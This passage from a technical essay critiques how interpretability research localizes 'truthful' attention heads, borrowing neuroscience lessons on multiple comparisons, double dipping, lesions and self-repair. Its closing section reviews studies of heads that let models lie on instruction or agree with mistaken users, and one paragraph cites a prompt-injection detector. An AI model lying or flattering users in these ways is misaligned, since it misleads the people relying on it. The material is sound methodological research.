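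About 51 of these uninformative heads would also pass an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, enough to fill a list of 48. Brain imaging has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014) put the number of tests in a typical experiment at roughly 50,000, one for each voxel (a small block of scanned tissue). The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which raises the passing score for the heads from 52.4% to 55.7%. Stelzer and colleagues consider the correction far too conservative for brain scans because it rejects real effects along with chance ones.

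An accuracy of 83.3% is 23 standard errors above 50%, too far to be luck, but the order of the heads could easily be due to luck. At that accuracy, the standard error is 1.1 points for one head's score and 1.5 points for the difference between two heads, or less if they tend to fail on the same answers. Two heads that are two points apart could well change places on a new sample, so the boundary between the 48th and 49th heads is probably arbitrary.

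The top score is also slightly too high, because Li and colleagues used the same validation answers to choose the best head and to report its accuracy. If ten heads were equally good, the highest score among them would exceed their true accuracy by about 1.7 points.

These errors grow quickly as the sample shrinks. Li and colleagues report that as few as 40 samples are enough to find the heads and directions. If these samples are questions, and a fifth of their answers are used to rank the heads as before, the ranking depends on about 58 answers. The standard error is then 6.6 points, the best uninformative head would score about 71%, and many of the heads were probably selected by chance. Yet the intervention still worked well with only 5% of the questions, or about 40. Perhaps it doesn't matter much exactly which heads one steers, as Wang and Veitch's success with random heads also suggests.

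### Answers to the same question

The calculation so far treats the 1,184 answers as independent, but each question has about seven of them. A probe that misclassifies one answer about Puff the Magic Dragon is likely to misclassify the others. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the mistake of treating related observations as independent. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

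The usual correction is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy, $n$ the number of answers and $m$ the number of answers per question, here about 7.2. The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly a probe's successes on one question go together. At $\rho = 0$ the answers are independent and the standard error at chance stays at 1.5 points. At $\rho = 1$ a probe gets all the answers to a question right or all of them wrong, so only the number of questions counts. A fifth of the 817 questions is about 163, which gives a standard error of 3.9 points. The best of 1,024 uninformative heads would then score about 63%.

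The 83.3% is still far too high to be luck, but the ranking becomes much less reliable. In this worst case, even heads five points apart could be in the wrong order. The actual case is somewhere between the two extremes, and finding out where requires measuring $\rho$.

The data split also matters. As Li and colleagues describe it, they split the question-answer pairs at random, not the questions. Each answer in the validation set then has about six other answers to the same question, many of them paraphrases, and about five of the six end up in the training set. A probe could learn from the training set that "smoking weed" is a false answer to the question about the song and then get credit for classifying "smoking marijuana" as false, without having learned anything about truth in general.

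This leak probably explains little of the 83.3%. Identifying the question doesn't help a probe, because every question has both true and false answers. To exploit the paraphrases for every question, a probe would have to memorize a group of true answers and a group of false ones for each, over 1,600 groups, which is far more than a probe with 128 weights can memorize. A probe on the full residual stream could memorize them, so comparing heads with whole layers on this kind of split would unfairly favour the layers.

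### Choosing and testing on the same data

Neuroscientists call the general error circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues define it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) as using the same dataset to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. This distorts the results whenever the statistic of interest depends on the selection criterion. When they applied standard methods to pure noise, they found spurious effects both in tests of how strongly brain areas respond and in analyses of activity patterns, such as decoding.

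A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows that the error can occur even when the data contain a real effect. The simulated brain region responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. An analyst looks for the region by picking the voxels that respond more to A than to D. This finds roughly the right place, but it favours voxels in which noise happened to raise the response to A. The selected region therefore seems to respond more to A than to B when tested on the same data (p < 0.01), although the true difference is zero. The apparent difference disappears on independent data.

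Suppose a researcher picks the heads that score best on TruthfulQA and then finds that they do worse on statements about medicine. This drop doesn't show that the heads specialize in common misconceptions, because some of them were picked for lucky scores on TruthfulQA and would score lower on any new data. The worst heads would improve for the same reason. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a similar example, in which researchers divide neurons by their initial activity and then find that the quiet ones have become more active.

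By this standard, Li and colleagues made only a mild error. They trained the probes on one set of answers, then used another set both to rank the heads and to report their accuracy, which inflates the reported accuracy by a point or two. This circularity would matter more for a claim that depends on small differences between heads, such as a comparison of the top 48 with the next 48.

### What falls below the threshold

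Splitting the data properly removes the bias in the scores of the selected heads, but it doesn't restore the heads that the selection left out. Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024), in *The tip of the iceberg*, argue that brain mapping has missed real signal in this way for decades. The usual methods test each location separately and display only those that pass a threshold. According to Noble and colleagues, when the real signal extends over most of the brain, only its strongest and simplest part survives. Other researchers then target these areas in their own studies, again with localizing methods, so each round of studies seems to confirm the last.

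Suppose that all 1,024 heads carry the same weak signal, and that a probe on any of them would be right 60% of the time on unlimited data. On 1,184 answers, the probes' scores will vary by chance from about 55% to 65%. The top 48 will average 63% and the bottom 48 about 57%. A diagram that coloured only the top 48 would show a sparse set of truthful heads scattered over the model, even though all the heads carry the same signal.

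A selection rule can also systematically discard informative heads. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) examines heads that help detect malicious instructions hidden in a text. An earlier detector, Attention Tracker, keeps only heads that attend less to the user's instruction during an attack. In one dataset, 41.7% of the heads attended more to the user's instruction during an attack, so Attention Tracker's rule excludes them. Yet these heads accounted for 27.1% of the total squared weight in a classifier that could use every head.

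Noble and colleagues also draw on the ideas that a brain area usually takes part in several mental functions and that several different systems can support the same function, which is why people sometimes recover language after brain damage. Both ideas apply to heads, but ranking heads by truth accuracy wouldn't reveal either one in a model, because it doesn't test what else the heads do or whether other heads could do the same job.

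They expect considerable specialization in the brain's basic processes, such as early vision, and they accept that localizing methods have taught researchers a lot about movement and language. But they object to treating the surviving areas as the whole mechanism.

### The case for localizers

Many neuroscientists still use their data to select small regions, for good reason. A region fixed in advance may miss an effect that occurs slightly elsewhere. In *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) explain that fitting the region to the data lets researchers allow for differences between experiments and find effects that earlier work gave them no reason to look for. They look for ways to keep this flexibility without the circularity.

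The most developed answer is the functional localizer, a short standard task that finds the same functional area in each person's brain. In *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants read sentences and lists of invented words such as "tuping" and "cusarists". The researchers took five large zones they had drawn from scans of 220 other people. In each zone, they kept the 10% of voxels whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to invented words.

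This rule always returns 10% of the voxels, just as Li and colleagues' rule always returns 48 heads, whatever the scores. The case for the language localizer rests on other evidence. Tuckute and colleagues require a contrast to isolate a mental process, give robust results in each person and find similar places in different people. The language contrast gives similar results whether people read or listen, and with other materials and tasks. The areas it finds also closely match groups of voxels whose activity rises and falls together while people rest, so the network can be found without the contrast.

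There is much less evidence for truthful heads. The style of a TruthfulQA answer often gives away its label, so the benchmark does not isolate truth. No one has shown that the same 48 heads are selected across several kinds of true and false statements. A counterpart to the resting-state check could be run without truth labels, by recording all the heads on ordinary text, grouping those whose outputs vary together, and seeing whether the 48 fall into one group.

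Selecting heads can also be useful even if it doesn't show where in the model a signal is located. Li and colleagues chose a few heads to disturb the model as little as possible. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the heads they left alone carry the same signal.

### How concentrated the signal is

The best evidence that the signal is widespread comes from *HalluTracer*. Its method picks one head per layer and averages the outputs of their probes over all layers. As a check, it replaced the best head in each layer with a random one, and then with the worst one. These are the AUROC values on held-out statements for Llama-2-7B, the successor of LLaMA-7B:

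| Dataset | Best head in each layer | Random head in each layer | Worst head in each layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval2 | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.787 |
| TrueFalse | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.917 |
| HELM | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.870 |

In all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, random heads came within 0.007 of the best. Using the five best heads in each layer, rather than just one, added at most 0.001.

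However, averaging over 32 layers could hide large differences between heads. If 32 probes had an AUROC of only 0.56 each and their errors were independent, together they would reach 0.787, far above any single layer. *HalluTracer* found that averaging gained only 0.006 to 0.052 over the best layer, so the layers' errors must overlap a great deal, and even the worst heads are probably well above chance on their own.

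The choice of layer was also unstable. For each of 18 combinations of model and dataset, *HalluTracer* selected the best single layer five times, each time on a different training set. Any two of the five sets shared three quarters of their data, yet the paper selected the same layer all five times in only four combinations. For Qwen2.5-7B on the HELM dataset, it selected a different layer each time.

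The contrast with LLaMA-7B, where many heads scored at chance, may come from TruthfulQA, whose false answers are popular misconceptions. In a weak model, only a few heads may encode that these answers are false, or respond to a stylistic cue in them. Settling this would require running both datasets on the same model and publishing every head's score.

Choi and colleagues report a more localized pattern, with the highest Truth Scores mostly in heads in the middle and later layers. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, 16 of the top 20 heads (80%) are in layers 10 to 31. But those layers contain 69% of all the heads, so 20 heads drawn at random would include at least 16 from those layers about one time in five.

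In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied the heads, looked for truth in neurons, which are smaller units than heads. Each neuron is a single number inside an attention or MLP block. They gave six models a choice between a true and a false answer to each TruthfulQA question and estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of each answer. They kept the neurons that consistently favoured the true answer and were among the most influential on at least 40% of the questions, which left between 35 and 655 neurons per model. Setting the 37 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to zero lowered its accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%, while setting 37 random neurons to zero had almost no effect.

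They took more care over selection than most. They applied the Bonferroni correction and, citing the neuroscience literature on double dipping, selected neurons on one half of the data and ran the statistical tests on the other. But they also set one threshold by hand for each model. They explain that too high a threshold left too few neurons for suppression to have much effect, while too low a threshold disrupted the model's ability to follow instructions. If they used the effect of suppression to choose the threshold, that effect isn't independent evidence of the neurons' role. The thresholds also determine how many neurons remain, so a count of 37 doesn't measure how concentrated truth is in the model.

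Li, Cao and colleagues tested whether the loss of accuracy was significant by evaluating each model ten times on TruthfulQA, changing only the order of the two answers, and treating the ten results as separate observations. This test has the problem that Lazic describes. It shows that the loss doesn't depend on the order of the answers, but not that it would recur with new questions. This hardly matters for a drop of 19 points, but OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell only from 50.8% to 49.4%, a drop smaller than the standard error of about 1.8 points that comes from having only 790 questions.

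### Whether different datasets select the same heads

If truthful heads track truth, selecting them with statements about cities, medicine or common myths should produce roughly the same set. No study seems to have tested this directly with single heads and literal truth. The closest evidence comes from Choi and colleagues, who scored Vicuna-7B's heads on questions with a supporting text and the heads of its image-reading descendants on questions about pictures. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.64, which is substantial given that the model, the dataset and the type of input all changed. However, these probes detect agreement with the supplied text or image rather than truth about the world.

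Even with a correlation of this size, the top heads on the two datasets could be quite different. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 12 to 16 of the top 48 heads on one dataset would also be in the top 48 on the other.

Whether 12 shared heads is a lot depends on the comparison. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicts between a prompt and their own knowledge, compares each overlap with that of two random sets of the same size. Two random sets of 48 heads out of 1,024 share 2.25 heads on average, and they share seven or more less than 1% of the time. But this comparison is too lenient if the heads selected on both datasets tend to be in the same layers. Two random sets of 48 drawn from the same ten layers, which contain 320 heads, would share about seven. An overlap of seven would look significant even though the sets agreed only on the layers. The random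 sets should therefore have the same number of heads in each layer as the real ones.

The near-zero correlation between the unrelated models Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B is little evidence about whether both have truthful heads. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping heads 3 and 18 along with their weights leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. Head 18 in one model therefore has no natural counterpart in a separately trained model, whereas Broca's area is in roughly the same place in most people.

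Choi and colleagues tried to work around this by rotating Vicuna's probe weights to match Mistral's as closely as possible, then scoring Mistral's heads with the rotated probes. The correlation with Mistral's own scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31, and they conclude that the two families partly share context-truthfulness. But they fitted the rotation to Mistral's own probes, so some increase was likely even if the families share nothing. Shuffling Vicuna's heads before fitting the rotation would show how large an increase the fitting alone produces.

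Studies of other abilities suggest how fragile lists of heads can be:

- The method of selection can matter a great deal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), two measures of a head's importance selected sets that shared 56.4% of their combined heads in one comparison. In another, two sets shared 7.5%.
- Ties can create agreement. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) found that the top ten heads of two versions of a model overlapped by 67% on one set of examples. Many heads had identical scores, and when the tie-breaking was random, the overlap fell to about 3%.
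- A fixed list can miss the heads that are active at a given moment. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) studied heads that fetch information from a long text and found that those in use at each step came from a wide range of heads, many of them outside even the top 100.

Two datasets could also give different head weights because of noise, so one needs to know how much the weights vary within each dataset. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* repeatedly resampled each dataset and compared the weights that its classifier gave to the heads. The similarity between resamples was 0.96 to 0.99 for three datasets, where 1 means identical weights up to scale. It was 0.80 for a smaller dataset, whose similarity to the other datasets was only 0.06 to 0.17. Noise cannot explain a gap this large, so the classifier relies on different heads for that dataset.

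### A procedure for selecting heads

A study that wanted to show that truth is concentrated in a few heads could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the number of heads, the type of probe and the token position before looking at any scores.
2. Divide the questions, not the answers, into three parts. Train the probes on the first, rank the heads on the second and report accuracy on the third. Repeat this with other divisions and record how often each head makes the list.
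3. Test the selected heads on a second dataset with different topics and wording, such as city statements balanced for negation. Apply the old probes unchanged to see whether the truth directions carry over, and train new ones to see whether the heads still carry the information.
4. Publish the scores of all 1,024 heads, with standard errors that count questions rather than answers.
5. Draw 1,000 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, and put them through step 3 as well.
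6. Train one more probe on all the heads outside the selected set.

Suppose the selected heads reach 80% on the second dataset. If the random sets average 79%, the layers carry the signal and the particular heads hardly matter. If the random sets average 60% and none reaches 80%, the selected heads stand out. Even then, the probe from step 6 might also reach 80%, just as Haxby's classifiers could still recognize faces without data from the fusiform area. The selected heads would then be a convenient place to read the signal, but not the only one.

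## Removing heads: what a lesion can show

Even when a probe on a head is highly accurate, the model may not need that head. Researchers can therefore remove heads and see what the model can no longer do. Neurologists have long reasoned this way about brain damage. They have learned not to assume that a part performs whatever task fails without it, or that a part has no role if nothing fails without it.

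### Inference from brain damage

Broca located speech in the left frontal lobe because his patients who had lost their speech had damage there. But Elimari and Lafargue cite early reports of patients who could not speak fluently although their Broca's area was intact, and of others who spoke normally despite damage to it. Broca's patient Leborgne also had damage to between 55% and 77% of three fibre tracts that connect Broca's area to other regions.

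In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley made the opposite case from experiments on rats. He removed different amounts of cortex from different places and tested the rats in mazes. How badly they did depended mostly on how much cortex he had removed and hardly at all on where, a result he called mass action. He also proposed equipotentiality, the idea that within large areas of cortex any part can do the work of any other. Elimari and Lafargue consider equipotentiality a mistake, because recovery after damage relies on particular tissue, such as the area next to the lesion or its counterpart in the other hemisphere. Lashley's comparison between amount and location is still useful for testing attention heads. If removing 48 random heads lowers a model's performance as much as removing the 48 truthful ones, the damage comes from the number of heads removed, not from what they encode.

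Anyone who infers a part's function from the effects of its loss must assume that the undamaged parts keep working as before. In 1994 the psychologist Martha Farah named this the locality assumption. She used simulations of small neural networks to argue that it often fails when the parts of a system interact.

Frisch (2014), in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, retells a First World War case that contradicts the assumption that a lesion leaves the rest of the system unchanged. A soldier had lost the primary visual cortex on one side, and with it half of his visual field. The normal point of sharpest vision, at the centre of gaze, was now at the edge of what he could see. A new point of sharpest vision developed further inside the remaining half, and it shifted with the size and distance of the objects he looked at.

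A second lesion can undo some of the harm from a first. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes the Sprague effect, in which damage to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, partly restores vision after damage to the visual cortex on the opposite side. From this result alone, one might wrongly conclude that the function of the colliculus is to impair sight.

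### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesion inference on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

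Losing any one of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves 385 whose loss stopped one or two games. Someone might call a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong the "Donkey Kong transistor".

No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. A transistor is a switch. A few switches make a logic gate, and gates make the adders and registers that any program can use. The sequence of instructions in memory is what makes a program Donkey Kong. Suppose a transistor takes part in one arithmetic operation and, of the three games, only Donkey Kong uses that operation before its first screen appears. Disabling the transistor will stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two games working, but the transistor does the same job for every program that uses the operation, and a fourth game might well need it too.

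The lesion result is correct, since Donkey Kong does need the transistor, but it would be a mistake to name the transistor after the game. Similarly, a head whose removal lowers a model's score on TruthfulQA may be processing negation or connecting the answer to the question. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. The closest equivalent for heads is a set of statements that differ in one operation, such as sentences about cities with and without "not".

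Jonas and Kording also accept that lesions work better in some cases. Removing the console's whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, and in some simple animals losing one neuron markedly changes behaviour. Nobody has established whether removing an attention head is more like removing a transistor or a whole graphics chip.

### When nothing seems to be missing

Removing any one of the 1,560 transistors that every game depended on caused general disruption. When a lesion makes every task fail, the failure of one task is little evidence of the part's role in it. Researchers therefore test other abilities too, ideally looking for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs the first task but not the second, and another lesion does the reverse.

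It is harder to avoid the opposite error of concluding that a part plays no role because its loss does no visible harm. A well-known dispute of this kind concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in monkeys. Neurons there change their firing as evidence for a choice accumulates, so their activity reflects the coming decision. If that activity helps form the decision, silencing LIP should disrupt the decision. Cooling a wider region that included LIP produced strong biases. Two later studies silenced LIP itself with the drug muscimol, but one found only small biases and the other found no effect.

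Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that other neurons had taken over. They silenced LIP on one side in four monkeys, covering about 1.5 times the volume silenced in the two earlier muscimol studies, and tracked the monkeys' choices through each session. Two monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots drifted left or right, and the other two judged which of two lights came on first. All four answered by looking left or right.

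In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they got about 60% of trials right when the correct answer was on that side and 80–100% when it was on the other. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. The fourth received a different treatment at varying doses, which may have hidden a similar trend.

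LIP itself had not recovered. Its neurons stayed silent throughout the session, and two monkeys tested at the end still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side. Either other areas or spared parts of LIP had taken over the task, which Jeurissen and colleagues sum up as "causation does not imply necessity". A researcher who looked only at the average over a long session could have concluded that LIP had no role in the decision.

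A lesion can also reveal a signal that predicts behaviour without contributing to it. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (Hou, Laamerad and colleagues, 2026) compared decision signals before and after silencing two visual areas, MT and V4. The researchers recorded local field potentials, which are voltage fluctuations in the tissue around neurons. These partly reflect input from elsewhere and continue when the local neurons stop firing. For each frequency band, the researchers calculated choice probability, which measures how well the signal predicts the monkey's choice, where 0.5 is chance.

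| Frequency band | Before silencing | After silencing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The monkeys performed worse after the silencing, so both areas normally contribute to the task. But the low-gamma signal predicted their choices about as well as before, even though the local neurons were no longer sending output to the rest of the brain. A classifier trained on that signal would have found information about the decision in activity that was not helping to make it.

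The loss of the high-gamma signal is weaker evidence that this signal contributes. High gamma closely tracks local firing, so it would disappear when the firing stopped, whether or not any later area used it.

### What to put in a head's place

Unlike a neuron silenced by a drug, a removed head must still output some vector, and the researcher has to choose which. Common choices are zeros, the head's average output (mean ablation), and its output on another, randomly chosen text (resample ablation).

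Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a way to compare them. They take pairs of statements that are identical except that one is true and the other false, and record a component's activation on each. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the false one minus the true one, then replacing the activation on the true statement with the value $v$ gives a dose of

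$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value it would have on the false statement. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so that $m = 4$, $\Delta = -2$ and the dose is $v - 4$:

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | +1 |
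| Resampled from another true statement | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| Average over a balanced dataset | 4 | 0 |
| Resampled from another false statement | 3.1 | −0.9 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

In this example, setting the component to zero pushes it four times as far towards "false" as a false statement would, rather than simply removing its signal. Setting it to the average of 4 is neutral here, but not for every pair. For a pair with activations of 4.6 and 4.4, the same average amounts to a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues worked with single neurons and similar units, but the arithmetic also applies to a head's activation along a truth direction.

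In the *Truth Neurons* study, Llama-3.1-8B chose the true answer only 43.3% of the time with 37 neurons set to zero. A model that had just lost the ability to tell true answers from false ones should score about 50%. The lower score might mean that the model defaulted to popular misconceptions, or that setting the neurons to zero pushed it towards false answers. Repeating the test at a dose of 0 would help distinguish between these explanations.

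### Self-repair

A language model's weights don't change during an ablation, so the model can't recover gradually as the monkeys did. Its later layers can still compensate within a single prediction if they already respond to what earlier layers add to the residual stream.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed this in a model with seven billion parameters. They ablated one layer at a time and measured the change in the model's score, or logit, for the word it considered most likely. A layer raises this score directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that use its output. Removing a layer should therefore lower the score by at least the layer's direct contribution, but for most layers the score fell by less. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, the heads of layer 20 contributed more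 than usual, and later MLP layers that normally lowered the score lowered it less. Randomly disabling parts of a network during training would encourage redundancy, but this model was not trained that way.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

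where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct next token and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the score. Resample ablation reduces this to about zero, so $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is −0.5. If the score drops by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Judging by the ablation alone, one would credit the head with less than half of what it contributes directly. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so that the prediction improved without the head.

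Some of this repair involves no response from any head or MLP. It comes from the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller. When there are no later layers to respond, the change in the score is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

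Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for 30% of self-repair. How often normalization amplifies the rest of the stream also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, this happened on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with the average and 100% with zeros.

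Another part of self-repair comes from later heads that lower the score of a word the model is about to repeat. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined a task in which three heads of GPT-2 Small copy the correct name from earlier in the sentence. Removing these copying heads leaves the later heads with less to suppress, which offsets part of the loss. Two of the suppressing heads explained 39% of the self-repair.

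Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent repair is of this kind, and they tested the idea on true and false statements. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether simple factual statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the dose to the core and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each of 81 later components:

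$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The first term doesn't depend on the core. The slope $\gamma_r$ shows how the component responds to the core, and a component with a negative slope is a counterweight. Suppose the core adds 4 to the margin for the correct verdict and a counterweight subtracts 1 in response. Setting the core to neutral removes both contributions, so the margin falls by 3 instead of 4. The counterweight's slope hasn't changed, but it looks as though the model has repaired a quarter of the damage.

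Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose these components because they raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. The same selection makes it doubtful that the core represents truth. In Llama-3-8B, the core neuron raises the scores of "true" and "yes" and lowers that of "false". Since the study used only statements that the model judged correctly, the word the model was about to write always matched the statement's truth value.

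The release of suppression also doesn't explain all self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured this release separately from the responses of other components. When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, self-repair totaled 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from remaining components increasing their contributions. The study also found compensation when it damaged heads without removing them. Storing the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision reduced those heads' direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the model's output fell by only 0.54.

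### Removing several heads at once

If heads can compensate for one another, researchers have to remove them together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads by ablating a primary set and then testing how much more each remaining head matters than it did before. As a check, it fixes a candidate head's output at its original value after removing the primary set, so that the head can't compensate, and measures how much performance drops. The two measures were positively correlated in 11 of 12 test cases.

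A more general approach comes from game theory. Zavaglia and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, one can infer the contribution of a brain region only from every combination of intact and damaged regions. If $v(S)$ is performance when only the parts in the set $S$ are intact, the Shapley value of part $i$ among $n$ parts is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \Big[ v\big(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big) \Big]$$

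Here $R$ runs over all possible orders of putting the parts back, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in $R$. The formula gives the average improvement from putting part $i$ back.

Take two heads, A and B, in a model that judges statements as true or false. It scores 80% with both heads and 50% with neither. The heads might be redundant, so that either is enough, or they might cooperate, so that the model needs both:

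| Intact heads | Accuracy if redundant | Accuracy if cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| A only | 80% | 50% |
| B only | 80% | 50% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

If two heads are redundant, removing either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. The Shapley value corrects this by averaging each head's contribution over every order in which the heads can be restored. Whichever head is restored first adds 30 points and the other adds none, so each head gets 15 of the 30 points.

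If the heads cooperate, removing either one costs 30 points, which suggests a total contribution of 60. The Shapley values are again 15 each. They add up correctly, but they don't reveal whether the heads duplicate each other or depend on each other. For that, one needs the interaction

$$v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

which is −30 points for the redundant heads and +30 for the cooperating ones.

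The number of combinations doubles with each added part. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations, but they had data from only 77 patients with damage on the left and 72 with damage on the right, so they had to train a classifier to predict the missing scores. For 48 heads there are about 281 trillion combinations. But researchers can run a model with any combination of heads, so they can estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

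Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, used a method that needs less compute and applied it to whole layers. They ran many trials, removing each layer with a probability of 20%, and fitted a regression to estimate each layer's average effect. For the two heads above, this method would estimate an effect of about 6 points for each head if they are redundant, because removing A matters only in the 20% of trials in which B is also missing. If the heads cooperate, the estimate would be about 24 points each. The method distinguishes the two cases, but its estimates depend on how much of the model the researcher removes at once.

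### Heads that matter for lying

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, told LLaMA-2-70b-chat either to be honest or to lie, and asked it whether simple statements were true. With the best prompts, it was over 95% correct when honest and under 5% correct when lying. To score that low, the model must still be able to tell which statements are true.

They then saved the heads' outputs from an honest run and copied them into a lying run on the same statement. Copying all 320 heads in layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. When they left out one head at a time, only 46 made a difference, and copying just those worked better than copying all 320 (83% against 64% on scientific facts). Copying in the other direction made the honest model lie, and its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 19.5%. *Representations in Motion* (2026), which patched single heads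 in a lying task, also found the strongest effects in a narrow band, layers 13 to 15.

The count of 46 heads is approximate. The search used 50 statements, so a head qualified if leaving it out lost even one correct answer. The search could also miss a head if another head could take over its role. The set carried over to other topics and prompts, but unevenly. With one pair of prompts, the patched lying model scored 98.1% on scientific facts, close to the honest model's 99.4%. With another pair, it scored only 40.2% on statements about inventions, compared with the honest model's 81.1%.

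The experiment also gives evidence about what the 46 heads encode. A head that encoded only whether the statement is true would produce the same output in the honest and lying runs, because the statement is the same, so copying its output from one run to the other would change nothing. The outputs of the heads that matter must therefore differ between the runs, and the obvious candidates for what they encode are the instruction and the answer the model is about to give. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the signal is a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit or something related to the answer tokens.

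Their probes point to better candidates for truth in the early and middle layers, where many probes trained on the honest model also worked on the lying one. After about layer 23, many gave reversed readings, so the earlier heads are more likely to track the statement whatever the instruction. Copying the 46 heads' outputs at the last 25 tokens raised accuracy from 4.4% to 83.0%, but copying them at only the final token raised it to 8.8%. A search limited to the final token, like Li and colleagues', might therefore miss heads that act at earlier tokens.

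*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) searched a model with 1,024 heads for those whose removal most reduced lying. Setting 12 of these heads to zero reduced the model's false answers to its rate of accidental errors. If those 12 heads had held the model's only information about what is true, removing them would have made it guess. Instead it gave correct answers, so the heads seem to help it lie rather than tell true from false.

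Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, chose heads by a method closer to the search for truthful heads. He ranked heads by how much their outputs differ between true and false statements, and again by how much they differ between users with correct and incorrect opinions. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 heads were in the top 15 of both rankings. Setting these 13 to zero raised the rate at which the model agreed with a mistaken user from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

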